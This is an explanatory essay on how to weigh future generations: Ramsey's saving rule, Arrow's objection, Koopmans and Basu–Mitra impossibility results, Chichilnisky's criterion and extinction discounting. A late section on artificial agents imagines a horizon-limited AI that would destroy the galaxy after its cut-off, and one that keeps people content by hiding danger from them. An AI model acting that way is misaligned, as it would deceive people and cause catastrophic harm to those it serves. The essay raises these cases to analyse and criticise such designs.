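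Lloyd likewise writes the strength of the duty to save n people at a distance t as Δ(t) × μ(n), where Δ is the discount for time and μ is the strength the duty would have if those people were in danger now. The fivefold increase depends on μ being proportional to the number of people. If μ grew only with the square root of the number, ten times as many people would make the duty 3.2 times as strong, and halving the weight for time would leave it 1.6 times as strong. Someone who thinks numbers count for very little could therefore believe that a generation's duty weakens as its actions affect more people further in the future.

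The calculation should also include the size of the effect on each person. The heavy and light users have the same number of successors, at the same distance in time, but the heavy users harm each successor about ten times as much. Any discount that treats the two generations alike leaves that ratio unchanged.

This multiplication suits a duty to help better than it suits a debt. A woman who owes a stranger £100 still owes him the full amount even if she cares half as much about him as about her friends. If Barry is right that later generations have an equal claim to the earth's resources, caring less about their wellbeing doesn't reduce what we owe them for the share we use.

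## How much must the present give up if every generation counts equally?

If wellbeing counts equally in every generation, a duty to do as much good as possible may require enormous sacrifices from people alive now. This duty is harder to fulfill than a duty to compensate later generations for the oil or copper we have used up, which has a limit. Economists have discussed the problem since 1928, when Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save.

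### Ramsey's saving problem

The more a nation saves, the less its people can consume now and the more their successors can consume later. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) looked for the saving plan that gives the greatest total enjoyment over all time, counting later enjoyment as much as present enjoyment. He assumed that the population never changes, that no disaster destroys the nation's savings, that no later generation selfishly spends them, and that inventions come only from accumulating wealth.

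Over an endless future, many plans have infinite total utility, so we can't pick the plan with the largest total. Ramsey therefore assumed that there is a highest level of enjoyment that wealth can bring, which he called bliss. He measured how far each year falls short of bliss and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall. That total can be finite if people approach bliss quickly enough.

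John Maynard Keynes showed Frank Ramsey how to find the best saving plan with almost no mathematics. Suppose a nation following that plan saves £100 million a year. If it saves £1 million less this year, it will take an extra hundredth of a year to become equally rich. It therefore spends that much longer at its present level of enjoyment and that much less time in bliss. On the best plan, this loss equals what people gain by consuming the extra £1 million. So the amount saved each year, multiplied by the enjoyment from an extra pound of consumption, must equal bliss minus present enjoyment.

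In symbols, let K be capital, F(K) the output it produces, c consumption, u(c) enjoyment and B bliss. Capital grows by whatever people don't consume, so dK/dt = F(K) − c. They want to minimise the total shortfall,

∫ (B − u(c)) dt.

Since dt = dK/(F(K) − c), they can do this by minimising (B − u(c))/(F(K) − c) at each level of capital. This ratio is the shortfall they put up with for each unit of capital they add. Setting its derivative with respect to c to zero gives

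(F(K) − c) × u′(c) = B − u(c),

which is Keynes's result again.

Ramsey's example is a family with an income of £500 a year. On his scale, bliss is 8 and a family that consumes £200 a year has an enjoyment of 3. At that level, an extra pound adds about a sixtieth of a unit of enjoyment. The family should save £300, because 300/60 = 5, the distance from 3 to 8. Ramsey admitted that such a rate is "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest".

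### The saving rate when returns are constant

The calculation is simpler if every unit of capital produces r units of output a year, however much capital there is. We can also drop the assumption that humanity lasts forever. A constant yearly risk of extinction reduces the weight on future utility in the same way as pure time preference, so δ can stand for either. If δ stands only for the risk of extinction, everyone who lives still counts equally.

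On the best plan, people can't gain by moving a little consumption from one year to the next. The return r must then equal δ + ηg, as in Ramsey's formula for discounting goods, so consumption should grow at the rate g = (r − δ)/η. If people invest a share s of output, capital grows at the rate s × r. It has to grow as fast as consumption, because otherwise people would either run out of capital or accumulate wealth that nobody ever uses. So s × r = (r − δ)/η, and the best share to save is

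s = (r − δ)/(ηr).

Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future* uses r = 4%, δ = 0.1% and η = 1, so the share of output saved is 3.9/4, or 97.5%. With δ = 0 and η = 2, the share is 50%, whatever the return. Ramsey's rule gives the same answer. When η = 2, we can write the enjoyment from consumption c as −1/c, so bliss is 0 and an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c². The rule then becomes saving × 1/c² = 1/c, so people should save as much as they consume, which is half of output.

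The last column of the table gives the time until people consume as much as they would have done if nobody had ever saved:

| Assumptions, with r = 4% | Share of output saved | Growth of consumption | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1%, η = 1 | 97.5% | 3.9% a year | 95 |
| δ = 0, η = 1.5 | 67% | 2.7% a year | 41 |
| δ = 0, η = 2 | 50% | 2% a year | 35 |
| δ = 0, η = 4 | 25% | 1% a year | 29 |

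In the first row, people at first consume a fortieth of what they produce, and about three generations live and die before consumption catches up.

That row depends heavily on η = 1, meaning that a 10% rise in consumption does as much good for a millionaire as for a poor person. After 500 years, people would still save 97.5% of their output despite being nearly 300 million times as rich. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption does only a quarter as much good once consumption has doubled, so there is less reason to make later people richer.

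The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) uses the same formula with Nicholas Stern's values and a 5% return, and gets a saving rate of 98%. It calls this rate outlandish, especially because the rate is the same however little capital a society starts with.

The model also assumes that returns never fall as capital accumulates, and that consumption grows only because people save. Mogensen reports an objection from Stern and the economist Brad DeLong that the best saving rate is much lower if productivity also rises by itself. In a standard growth model in which capital earns 30% of output and technology raises consumption by 2% a year, the best long-run saving rate is only about 29% when δ = 0.1% and η = 1. Partha Dasgupta replies that "capital" should include skills and nature as well as machines, which makes more of what looks like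 free progress a result of investment. Mogensen adds that the rate could fall far below 97.5% and still seem excessive. He cites an estimate of up to 50% from a more realistic model that James Mirrlees published in 1967.

### Arrow's objection

Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, argued that we can't ask any generation to save this much, and so can't give all generations equal weight. He imagined a world, also described in a 1999 paper, where every generation receives the same goods and can't store them. Only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up adds a little to what every later generation consumes. The first generation's loss is finite and infinitely many generations gain, so however much it has already given up, it would do more good by giving up more.

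Suppose each generation receives 100 units, η = 1, and each unit that the first generation gives up adds a thousandth of a unit to every later generation's consumption. If 1,000 generations follow, the first should give up nothing. If 2,000 follow, it should give up half its units, and if 100,000 follow, it should give up 99% of them.

*Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) recommends giving equal weight to everyone who comes to exist, while allowing for the chance that humanity dies out first. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, or about 33 generations. The first generation in the example would then have no reason to invest. But allowing for extinction doesn't help when capital earns 4% a year, because the saving rate of 97.5% already includes the same risk.

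Arrow then considered investments available to every generation. He cited evidence that η is 1.5 or less, which implies saving at least two-thirds of output when δ = 0, and called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He concluded that pure time preference must be positive, and tentatively suggested a rate of about 1%.

In his own model, however, with r = 4% and η = 1.5, a rate of 1% reduces saving only from 67% to 50%. Reducing it to 25% would take a rate of 2.5%, and a person living 500 years from now would then count for less than 1/200,000 as much as one of us.

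### Raising η or borrowing from richer successors

Dasgupta suggests using a value of η between 2 and 4 instead of discounting later wellbeing. With δ = 0, people would save 50% of output if η is 2 and 25% if η is 4. Choosing η in this range seems a natural way to express the idea that poor people shouldn't make great sacrifices for rich ones.

But the same η also applies to rich and poor people who are alive now. Mogensen calculates that with η = 2, someone who consumes $36,000 a year should give up as much as half of it (about $18,000) to prevent a 1% loss ($3.60) to someone who consumes $360. So a higher η means we should sacrifice less for rich successors but even more for poor contemporaries, and more for any later people who turn out to be poorer than we are.

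For some projects, the present generation can pass the cost on to its successors. Suppose £10 million spent on flood defences today would prevent £100 million of damage in 50 years. If people pay for the defences by investing £10 million less in assets that return 4% a year, their successors inherit about £71 million less but avoid £100 million of damage. The successors are better off by about £29 million, and nobody today consumes less.

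This is a good answer to people who say the present generation can't afford such projects. But it doesn't solve Ramsey's problem of how much wealth to leave in total. A generation that saves more for its successors and then leaves them an equal debt has made them no richer. And someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing may think the present generation should pay for the flood defences and also keep up its other investments.

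### Letting people favour themselves

Arrow also defended discounting by arguing that morality allows each generation to favour itself to some degree. A generation could give full weight to its own wellbeing and a smaller, equal weight to that of every later generation. Each generation would then decide how much to leave to its successors, knowing that the next would also favour itself. Drawing on work by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, Arrow argued that saving would then follow roughly the path that exponential discounting recommends, even though no generation thinks the year 3000 matters less than the year 2500.

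Mogensen doubts that such favouritism can limit our duties once we consider the whole future. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, about 10^16 people could live in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. Suppose you could reduce the risk by that much only by giving up your life. You could refuse on grounds of self-concern only if you were allowed to value your life at least 100 million times as much as a stranger's.

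Anyone allowed to give their own interests that much extra weight could also refuse much smaller sacrifices, such as a one-in-50,000 risk of death to save 1,000 people for certain. Mogensen thinks the weight might have to exceed 10^20 if we include the possibility that humanity settles other planets or that computers have minds. You could then refuse to save billions of people even if the risk to you were smaller than that of driving to the supermarket. This is a strong argument against multiplying one's own interests by a fixed number, but someone could limit sacrifice in other ways.

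Derek Parfit preferred to limit the sacrifice directly. He thought that people who discount the future because they fear excessive demands really believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for its successors, not that later benefits matter less.

The difference between discounting the future and limiting present sacrifice matters when two options demand the same from the present. Suppose we can prevent either 1,000 deaths in 50 years or a million deaths in 1,000 years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the nearer deaths count as 608 and the later ones as only 48, so a discounter would prevent the smaller catastrophe. A limit on sacrifice would let us refuse to prevent either if doing so demanded too much, but it would give us no reason to choose the smaller.

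Parfit doesn't say where the limit lies. A fixed limit is also hard to accept, because a generation that had reached it could refuse to spend another pound, even to prevent human extinction. So the limit should probably rise with what is at stake, and we would then need to know how fast it should rise.

### Does it depend on which lives count?

Mogensen thinks utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, is more likely to require rich people to spend most of their money on the far future, letting the poor go without, than to require them to give it to the poor. He thinks philosophers, who usually use giving to the poor as their example, have misunderstood what the view would demand in practice. He mentions Tyler Cowen's suggestion that it might even favour giving money to the rich, who earn higher returns on it and so might raise long-run growth.

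Mogensen's figure of 100 million lives depends on the view that an extra happy person makes the world better, which many philosophers deny. He argues that the far future is also overwhelmingly important on several other views.

One such view ranks outcomes by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Preventing extinction may then have no value if later people would be only as well off as everyone before them, but improving their lives could matter enormously. Suppose a trillion people will ever live, each with a wellbeing of 10, and 900 billion of them are still to come. Curing 1,000 people of an illness that would reduce their wellbeing to zero adds 10,000 units in total. Raising the wellbeing of the 900 billion by 1% adds 90 billion units, so any chance of doing so greater than one in nine million would be worth more than the cure.

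Other philosophers think that adding a happy life is neutral but adding a miserable one is bad. On this view, we should concentrate on preventing terrible lives rather than on ensuring that humanity survives. Mogensen's example is infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills young children and affects about one in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, over 30 billion of 10^16 future people would have it.

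His argument also extends to views that count only wellbeing above some critical level, and to views on which each extra life adds less value the more people there are. The argument fails if populations of different sizes can't be compared at all. Mogensen finds that view hard to believe, because it implies that a world of blissful people is no better than a slightly larger world of people who only suffer.

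### Fair shares, emergencies and who bears the burden

Some familiar replies to the charge that utilitarianism demands too much also work less well for the far future. The philosopher Liam Murphy holds that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone did their part. This greatly reduces what each rich person owes the poor, since many people could share the cost. But the saving rate of 97.5% is already the rate required when every generation does its part. If we expected the next generation to squander our savings, we would have *less* reason to save.

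Mogensen argues that even if our ancestors saved too little, Murphy's reason for the limit doesn't justify our saving less. Murphy thinks that when others refuse to do their duty, it remains theirs rather than becoming ours. This doesn't apply to our ancestors, because the dead can no longer do their duty.

Elizabeth Ashford has attributed the heavy demands to the state of the world, where extreme poverty creates a constant emergency. But in Ramsey's model, the saving rate is very high even though everyone alive at the same time is equally well off. The rate is high because capital is productive, which we would normally consider a good thing.

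David Sobel argues that less demanding moralities are harsher, because they let the poor die so that the rich can keep their luxuries. Mogensen used to find this persuasive. But if utilitarianism sends our help to the far future, it also places a heavy burden on today's poor. It is also hard to say that a less demanding morality burdens future people, since most of them would never exist if we acted differently. The exception is people whose lives aren't worth living, and preventing extinction would probably increase their number.

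### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that even people who reject utilitarianism should usually put the far future first in their most important decisions. Their argument has two premises:

1. If one option is vastly better than the others, choosing it violates no serious moral prohibition, and the personal costs that might excuse us are comparatively small, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
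2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.

It follows that in those decisions we ought to choose an option close to the best overall. Greaves and MacAskill argue separately, using expected value, that such options are also close to the best for the far future. Together, these claims imply that we ought to choose an option close to the best for the far future.

They support the first premise with cases where high stakes override ordinary permissions. In wartime, people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. The premise is weaker than utilitarianism because it allows that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong whatever is at stake, and that you may always be allowed to save your own child.

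The second premise is most plausible for someone who has already decided how much to give to charity. Giving that money to reduce the risk of extinction rather than to distribute bed nets costs the donor nothing extra. Choosing a different career may require some sacrifice, but usually not enough to excuse refusing on that ground alone.

Some philosophers reject the first premise because they think outcomes can't be good or bad overall. Greaves and MacAskill reply that these philosophers must still explain why we may break a small promise when a lot is at stake. They think this explanation will probably support a similar argument.

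Others think that tiny benefits to many people can't add up to a reason to neglect one person's serious need. A donation to reduce the risk of extinction gives each future person only a minute chance of a benefit. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton might have been obliged to fight in the Second World War, and a citizen might be obliged to vote, even though the expected benefit to any other individual is tiny. But they concede in a note that neither case involves passing over identified people whom one could save. That difference seems important, because a donor who gives to reduce extinction risk instead of preventing malaria may be choosing to let particular children die, and those children would lose far more than the small amount the donor gives up.

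Another objection is that we have less reason to improve the future if our choices also determine who will live in it. Greaves and MacAskill point out that this would undermine most of the case for fighting climate change, since climate policies also change who is born. This is a good reply when the aim is to make later lives better, but it is less convincing when the aim is to prevent extinction, because someone can consistently want future people to have good lives, whoever they are, without thinking we must ensure that any exist.

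Greaves and MacAskill also don't think their argument could justify atrocities. Its first premise excludes actions that violate serious moral prohibitions, as atrocities do, and there is nearly always another way to do about as much good. They say that if the French Revolution helped to bring about liberal democracy, France could still have achieved it without the guillotine.

The argument is weakest as an answer to how much we should give up in total. It applies only when the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and saving 97.5% of one's income isn't a small sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is an absolute limit to the sacrifice morality can require, rich societies and nearly everyone in them are nowhere near it. Their reply supports doing much more than we do now, but it doesn't settle how much a rich society would have to do before it could stop.

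## Can an agent rank futures that never end?

Ramsey's way of comparing endless futures works only when the total shortfall from bliss is finite. Suppose every generation has a wellbeing of either 1 or 0, and consider two futures:

- Odd: (1, 0, 1, 0, …), where the odd-numbered generations have good lives
- Even: (0, 1, 0, 1, …), where the even-numbered generations do

Total wellbeing is infinite in both Odd and Even, and so is the shortfall from a world where everyone has 1. An agent that compares totals can't choose between the two, or even prefer (1, 1, 1, 1, …) to either of them.

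The agent might fall back on two principles. Under equal treatment, a future stays equally good if generations trade places. Under the Pareto principle, a future is better if someone gains and nobody loses. These never conflict when there are finitely many generations. But Odd, (1, 0, 1, 0, …), contains infinitely many 1s and 0s, so we can rearrange it into (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, …). By equal treatment, the rearranged future is as good as Odd. By the Pareto principle, it is better, because generations 2, 6, 10 and so on have gained and nobody has lost.

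Economists therefore usually allow swaps among only finitely many generations. This finite equal treatment seems the least that an opponent of pure time preference should accept. It doesn't settle the choice between Odd and Even, because no finite number of swaps turns one into the other.

### Koopmans on impatience

Koopmans showed in 1960 that an agent whose ranking of endless futures meets a few simple postulates must be impatient, at least for broad classes of futures. Besides the independence between periods that turns utility into a sum, his main postulates were:

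- Continuity: a small change in a future can't cause a jump in its ranking.
- Sensitivity: a change in what happens first sometimes matters.
- Stationarity: if two futures begin the same way, removing that shared beginning and moving everything else forward doesn't change which is better.

Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out a version that Koopmans published in 1972. It adds that a future can't be worse if every generation does at least as well. The agent must then maximise

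U = (1 − α) × Σ α^(t−1) × u(x_t), with α between 0 and 1,

where x_t is the wellbeing of generation t and α is the discount factor per generation. The factor 1 − α only sets the scale. With α = 0.9 and u(x) = x, Odd scores 0.53 and Even scores 0.47.

To see why α can't equal 1, suppose an agent adds up wellbeing without discounting whenever two futures differ for only finitely many generations. It compares (1, 0, 0, …) with (0, ε, ε, ε, …), where ε is tiny. If ε is a thousandth, the first 1,001 generations to receive it together gain more than the 1 unit that the first generation loses, so the future with ε is better. The same conclusion holds for any other positive ε. But as ε shrinks, that future comes as close as we like to (0, 0, 0, …). By continuity, (0, 0, 0, …) must then be at least as good as (1, 0, 0, …), which is absurd.

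The argument depends on what counts as a small change. Koopmans measured the distance between two futures by the largest difference for any one generation, so a change of a millionth of a unit for each of infinitely many generations counts as small. Someone who cares equally about all generations can reply that it isn't small. Lauwers notes that other measures of distance give other kinds of continuity, and under one of them every ranking is continuous.

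Koopmans's result also sets no minimum discount rate, since α could be 0.999999. According to Chichilnisky and colleagues, he was mainly concerned with the preferences of a single consumer, not with what a society ought to do. He later admitted to "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations, but let the mathematical conflict override it. In his Nobel lecture, he called it "perhaps a pity, but not a sin" that discounting denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption, since reaching that level would require too much sacrifice from the present.

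### Equal treatment and numerical scores

In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) showed that no complete ranking can satisfy continuity, the Pareto principle and finite equal treatment, a result he credits to the economist Menahem Yaari. A ranking is complete if, for every pair of futures, it places one above the other or ranks them as equally good.

In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped the continuity requirement and proved that no numerical score that is higher for better futures can respect both the Pareto principle and finite equal treatment. Diamond's theorem follows from theirs, because any complete and continuous ranking that respects the Pareto principle can be turned into a score by assigning each future the constant level of wellbeing that would be equally good.

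The proof needs only wellbeing levels of 0 and 1:

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let F(r) be the future where generation n has 1 if qₙ is below r, and 0 otherwise.
2. Raise one of the 0s in F(r) to 1 and call the result F⁺(r). By the Pareto principle it scores higher than F(r), so there is a gap between the two scores.
3. Take any larger number s. Infinitely many generations have 1 in F(s) but 0 in F(r). With at most one swap, we can give the extra 1 in F⁺(r) to one of those generations. Everyone then does at least as well in F(s), and some do better, so F(s) scores higher than F⁺(r).
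4. The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such score exists.

This matters for any agent with a utility function over whole histories, because such a function is a numerical score. If the agent's possible histories include all these futures, its utility function must either treat some generations unequally or ignore some improvements. The theorem doesn't require the unequal treatment to favour earlier generations, since a utility function that gave later generations more weight over some stretch of dates would also violate equal treatment.

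### Rankings that nobody can write down

An agent could give up scores and keep a complete ranking. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete ranking satisfies both principles. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many choices have been made without giving a rule for making them. The proof therefore shows that such a ranking exists, but not how the ranking compares Odd and Even.

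No better proof can fill this gap. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2010) shows that any such ranking would give us a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the collection and others outside it. Proving that such a collection exists requires the axiom of choice, so nobody can describe the ranking explicitly.

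Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, also concluded that nobody can describe such a ranking and that the axioms used in almost all of economics can't settle whether one exists. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction with the same title, give a counterexample to his first theorem but find that his other results stand.

An agent can't act on a ranking it can't work out. But these results rule out only complete rankings, and an agent that can compare the options it faces may not need to compare every conceivable pair of futures.

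Kenneth Arrow treated Koopmans's reasoning as the "strong" argument for discounting, and the excessive sacrifices in Ramsey's model as the "weak" one. Koopmans's argument is strong only for someone who insists on a complete and continuous ranking of all endless futures. These theorems show that certain conditions can't all hold together. They don't establish which condition to give up, or prove that later wellbeing is worth less.

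### Comparing running totals

Two economists, Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, proposed in 1965 to compare totals up to each date instead of totals for all time. On one version of this overtaking criterion, a future is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high at every date from some point on:

| Generations counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
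| Odd | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Even | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Odd is ahead at every odd date and never behind, so it is better. On a stricter version, which requires a lead at every date, neither future is better because they are repeatedly tied.

It seems strange to prefer Odd merely because its good generations come first in each pair. We can avoid this by comparing totals only at every second date, which makes Odd and Even equally good. This amounts to allowing infinitely many swaps, as long as they all stay within blocks of the same length.

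If we allow these swaps, we must give up either stationarity or the Pareto principle. Swapping the first two generations of Odd gives (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), which is as good as Odd and therefore as good as Even. This future and Even both begin with 0, so by stationarity they remain equally good when we remove that 0. This leaves (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) and Odd. Since Odd is as good as Even, (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) must also be as good as Even, which is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). But the first generation is better off in the former and nobody is worse off, so by the Pareto principle the former is better.

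Some futures remain impossible to compare either way. One future might have one good generation, then two bad, four good, eight bad and so on, while another has good and bad reversed. As generations are added, the running totals favor each future in turn, forever, by ever larger margins. The criterion also does nothing about the sacrifices that troubled Arrow.

### Adding weight for the long run

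Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, requires that neither the present nor the future dictate society's choices. The present dictates if, whenever one future ranks above another, there is some date after which no changes to either future could reverse the ranking. Discounting meets this condition when wellbeing has an upper and a lower limit.

Lauwers illustrates the danger with a forest. People can cut it lightly forever, which gives every generation a utility of 0.25. Or some number of generations can accept 0.1 so that the same number after them can have 1, but then the forest is gone and every later generation gets 0. Whatever the discount rate, some plan of the second kind scores about 0.30, which is higher than 0.25. At a rate of 1% per generation, people hold back for about 80 generations and then use up the forest over the next 80. At 0.1%, each stage lasts about 800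 generations, so the lower rate delays the loss of the forest but doesn't prevent it.

Chichilnisky's rule adds a term for the long run:

U = Σ λ_t × x_t + φ(x).

The weights λ_t are positive and have a finite sum, as discount weights do. The term φ depends only on how the future goes in the limit, so changes to finitely many generations never affect it. If wellbeing settles down to a constant level, φ can simply be a multiple of that level. Odd and Even never settle down, so we have to choose how to read them. Here are some possibilities, with half the weight on a discounted sum (α = 0.9) and half on the long run:

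| How the rule measures the long run | Odd | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level that keeps recurring | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Long-run average | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Level in odd-numbered generations | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Level in even-numbered generations | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Her theorem requires a φ that works for every bounded future and is additive, meaning that the value of two futures added together is the sum of their separate values. The lowest recurring level isn't additive, because it is 0 for both Odd and Even but 1 for their sum, (1, 1, 1, 1, …). The long-run average is additive but doesn't exist for some futures, such as the one with ever longer good and bad periods. Lauwers points out that nobody can explicitly construct a φ that meets both requirements. One standard proof that such a φ exists amounts, for these futures, to choosing one of the last two rows of the table, and the theory doesn't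 determine which. An agent can avoid the problem by considering only futures with a well-defined long run, or by giving up additivity.

Even when the limit is clear, the rule can lead an agent to delay forever. Suppose every generation has a utility of 0.5, but at any time people can accept 20 generations at 0 to secure 0.6 for everyone afterwards. With the weights in the table, making this sacrifice after at least 14 generations is better than never making it. But waiting one more generation is always better still, because discounting shrinks the loss while the long-run gain stays the same. No date is best, and an agent that always waits for a better one never secures the gain.

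### Weights that don't add up date by date

Equal weights on all dates seem impossible if they must sum to 1. Any positive weight, repeated often enough, adds up to more than 1, and infinitely many zeros add up to 0. This argument assumes that the weight of an infinite set of dates is the sum of the weights of its members, a property called countable additivity.

An agent can instead require only that the weights of two separate groups of generations add up to the weight of both together. The odd-numbered generations can then have a combined weight of one half, although each of them has a weight of 0. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) allows weights of this kind. These include Banach–Mazur limits, which give a future the same value after we remove its first generation and move the rest forward. Removing the first generation of Even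 leaves Odd, so the two have the same value. They add up to (1, 1, 1, 1, …), which has a value of 1, so each has a value of one half.

Unfortunately, no individual generation then matters. A trillion good generations followed by nothing would have the same value as nothing from the start. This is the dictatorship of the future that Chichilnisky wanted to avoid.

Dong-Xuan and Bich propose a cautious compromise. The agent values a future under many different weightings, adds to each result a penalty that is larger for less plausible weightings, and takes the lowest total. If the agent gives no penalty to Banach–Mazur limits or to discount factors of at least 0.9, and rules out all other weightings, the lowest value is 0.50 for Odd and 0.47 for Even, so it ranks Odd slightly higher. But (1, 0, 0, …) scores 0, the same as (0, 0, 0, …), so a benefit to the first generation alone still adds no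 value. An agent that reapplies such a rule over time may also abandon its earlier plans.

Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2018), in *A Not so Myopic Axiomatization of Discounting*, offer a test for comparing these approaches, which tracks the value of a permanent gain of one unit as it starts later and later. Under discounting this value falls to 0, under a Banach–Mazur limit it stays at 1, and under Chichilnisky's rule it falls towards a level in between, which is one half for the weights in the table. They also construct a rule for which the value falls to 0 even though changes in the remote future can still affect the ranking, so the test can't detect every kind of concern for the distant future.

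### Making the expected total finite

The economist Peter Hammond, with Chichilnisky and Stern, avoids the problem by denying that we have to rank every endless future. In *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (2020), they point out that humanity will eventually die out, if only because the sun will make Earth uninhabitable. As in their 2018 paper, they discount later wellbeing only for the risk of extinction.

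Suppose each generation has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Generation t then exists with probability 0.9^(t−1), and the expected number of generations is ten. A world that follows the pattern of Odd for as long as it lasts has an expected total of 5.3, and one that follows Even has 4.7. The Odd world is better because its good generations are more likely to exist.

Their justification begins with an impartial person who imagines having an equal chance of being anyone. With infinitely many people, such a lottery is impossible, because each person's chance would have to be 0. So they instead make the chances equal conditional on each person's generation coming into existence. In the example, with one person per generation, the first person's chance is 1/10 and the tenth person's is about 1/26. This lottery exists only if the expected number of people is finite. They also assume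 that each person's wellbeing has an upper and a lower limit, and that a person who never exists counts as 0.

The expected number of future people can be infinite even if extinction is certain. If each generation is 20% larger than the last and has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the expected size grows by 8% per generation. A comment on the forum post *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* gives a simpler example: someone has a 1/2 chance of living 2 years, a 1/4 chance of living 4 years, a 1/8 chance of living 8 years and so on. Every possible life is finite, but the expected length is infinite because each possibility adds one year to it.

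The approach also gives no answer for someone who thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that humanity will last forever, because the expected number of people is then infinite and the original problem returns. It is hard to know whether that chance is exactly zero, and a theory of how to value the future seems fragile if it depends on this. Still, the method works well for any agent willing to ignore such possibilities, and it does not require the axiom of choice.

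### A fixed horizon for artificial agents

Some designers of artificial agents have proposed avoiding infinity by ignoring everything after a certain date. Eliezer Yudkowsky described meeting people who hoped to build artificial general intelligence and planned to cut off their system's horizon after a thousand years. He objected that such a system would be willing to blow up the galaxy as long as the explosion came in year 1,001.

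A small change in the cut-off date can also change the ranking. With one generation per time step, Odd and Even are equally good up to step 1,000, with 500 good generations each. If the cut-off is step 1,001, Odd is better because it has one more good generation.

One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that people living in year 1,000 wouldn't want the galaxy to explode a year later, so a system that aims to leave the world as people want it would prevent the explosion. This reply helps if the system cares whether people get what they want, and not just how they feel before the cut-off. Otherwise it could keep them happy by hiding the danger. The system would also protect the future only as far as those people cared about it. If they cared only about the next century, it would have no reason to prevent a disaster in year 1,200.

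Expecting life to end by a certain date is different from thinking it doesn't matter whether it does, according to a comment on *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*. The cut-off therefore needs more support than the claim that life probably won't last that long. An agent that only expects life to end by then can revise that expectation when new evidence arrives, but an agent with the cut-off in its utility function would have no reason to change its plans.

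### Bounded utility over whole histories

A less drastic proposal is to put an upper limit on the utility of an entire history, without fixing a date after which nothing matters. For example, let N be the number of good generations in a history and let its utility be

U = N/(N + 1,000).

Utility then approaches 1 but never exceeds it. A one-in-a-million chance of an endless good future adds at most a millionth to expected utility, so remote possibilities can no longer dominate every decision. This limit is much stronger than the one in extinction discounting, which applies to each person, so the total can grow with the population.

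But an agent with this utility function cares less about each additional good generation the more there have already been. The first adds about a thousandth to utility. After a million, another adds only about a billionth, although the people in it enjoy their lives just as much. If N includes past generations, the agent's concern for people alive today depends on how well things went in the distant past.

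Yudkowsky called it a grave mistake to give an artificial agent a bounded utility function if your own is unbounded, because the agent might give up infinite potential for the sake of easier mathematics. Another commenter asked why he assumed that anyone's utility function is unbounded. A third warned that an agent without a bound might do almost anything for a tiny chance of an astronomically good outcome. Yudkowsky's objection is a good one against designers who choose a bound only for convenience, but his only alternative was to tell them to find a way to deal with unbounded utility.

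A bound doesn't avoid Basu and Mitra's theorem either, since their proof applies to any numerical score, however small its range. In this example, the agent gives up the Pareto principle for endless futures. Odd, Even and (1, 1, 1, 1, …) all have infinitely many good generations, so all three get the maximum utility of 1. To rank the third future above the other two, the designer could add a term for the long-run average, which is 1 for the third and one half for Odd and Even. But suffering limited to the first million generations doesn't change that average, so the agent would still be indifferent to whether they suffer.

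## How much weight is left once we allow for uncertainty?

An agent can care equally about every generation and still expect to have little effect on the distant future. Nobody may be alive in the year 3000, or many people may be alive but later events may have undone whatever we do for them today. We need to estimate these possibilities separately, although each lowers the expected value of acting now and so can look like a discount rate.

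### The chance that nobody will be there

Stern's δ of 0.1% a year allows only for the risk of extinction. If that risk never changes, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving each century and can expect to last another 1,000 years. A benefit to people 1,000 years from now then counts for 37% as much as the same benefit today, because that is the chance that anyone will be alive to receive it.

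A pure time preference of 0.1% would give the same number, but evidence could not change that rate. A discount rate based on extinction risk should fall if we learn that engineered viruses are easier to contain than we feared. Someone who knew that humanity would still exist in 1,000 years would have no reason left to discount the wellbeing of people living then.

A discount rate based on extinction risk should include only risks that the choice doesn't affect. An analyst can use a rate of 0.1% a year to appraise a sea wall, because humanity's chance of survival is the same with or without it. But suppose a programme against engineered viruses would halve the total risk of extinction to 0.05% a year. Humanity's expected future would then grow from 1,000 years to 2,000. An analyst who discounted at 0.1% whether or not the programme went ahead would leave out its main benefit.

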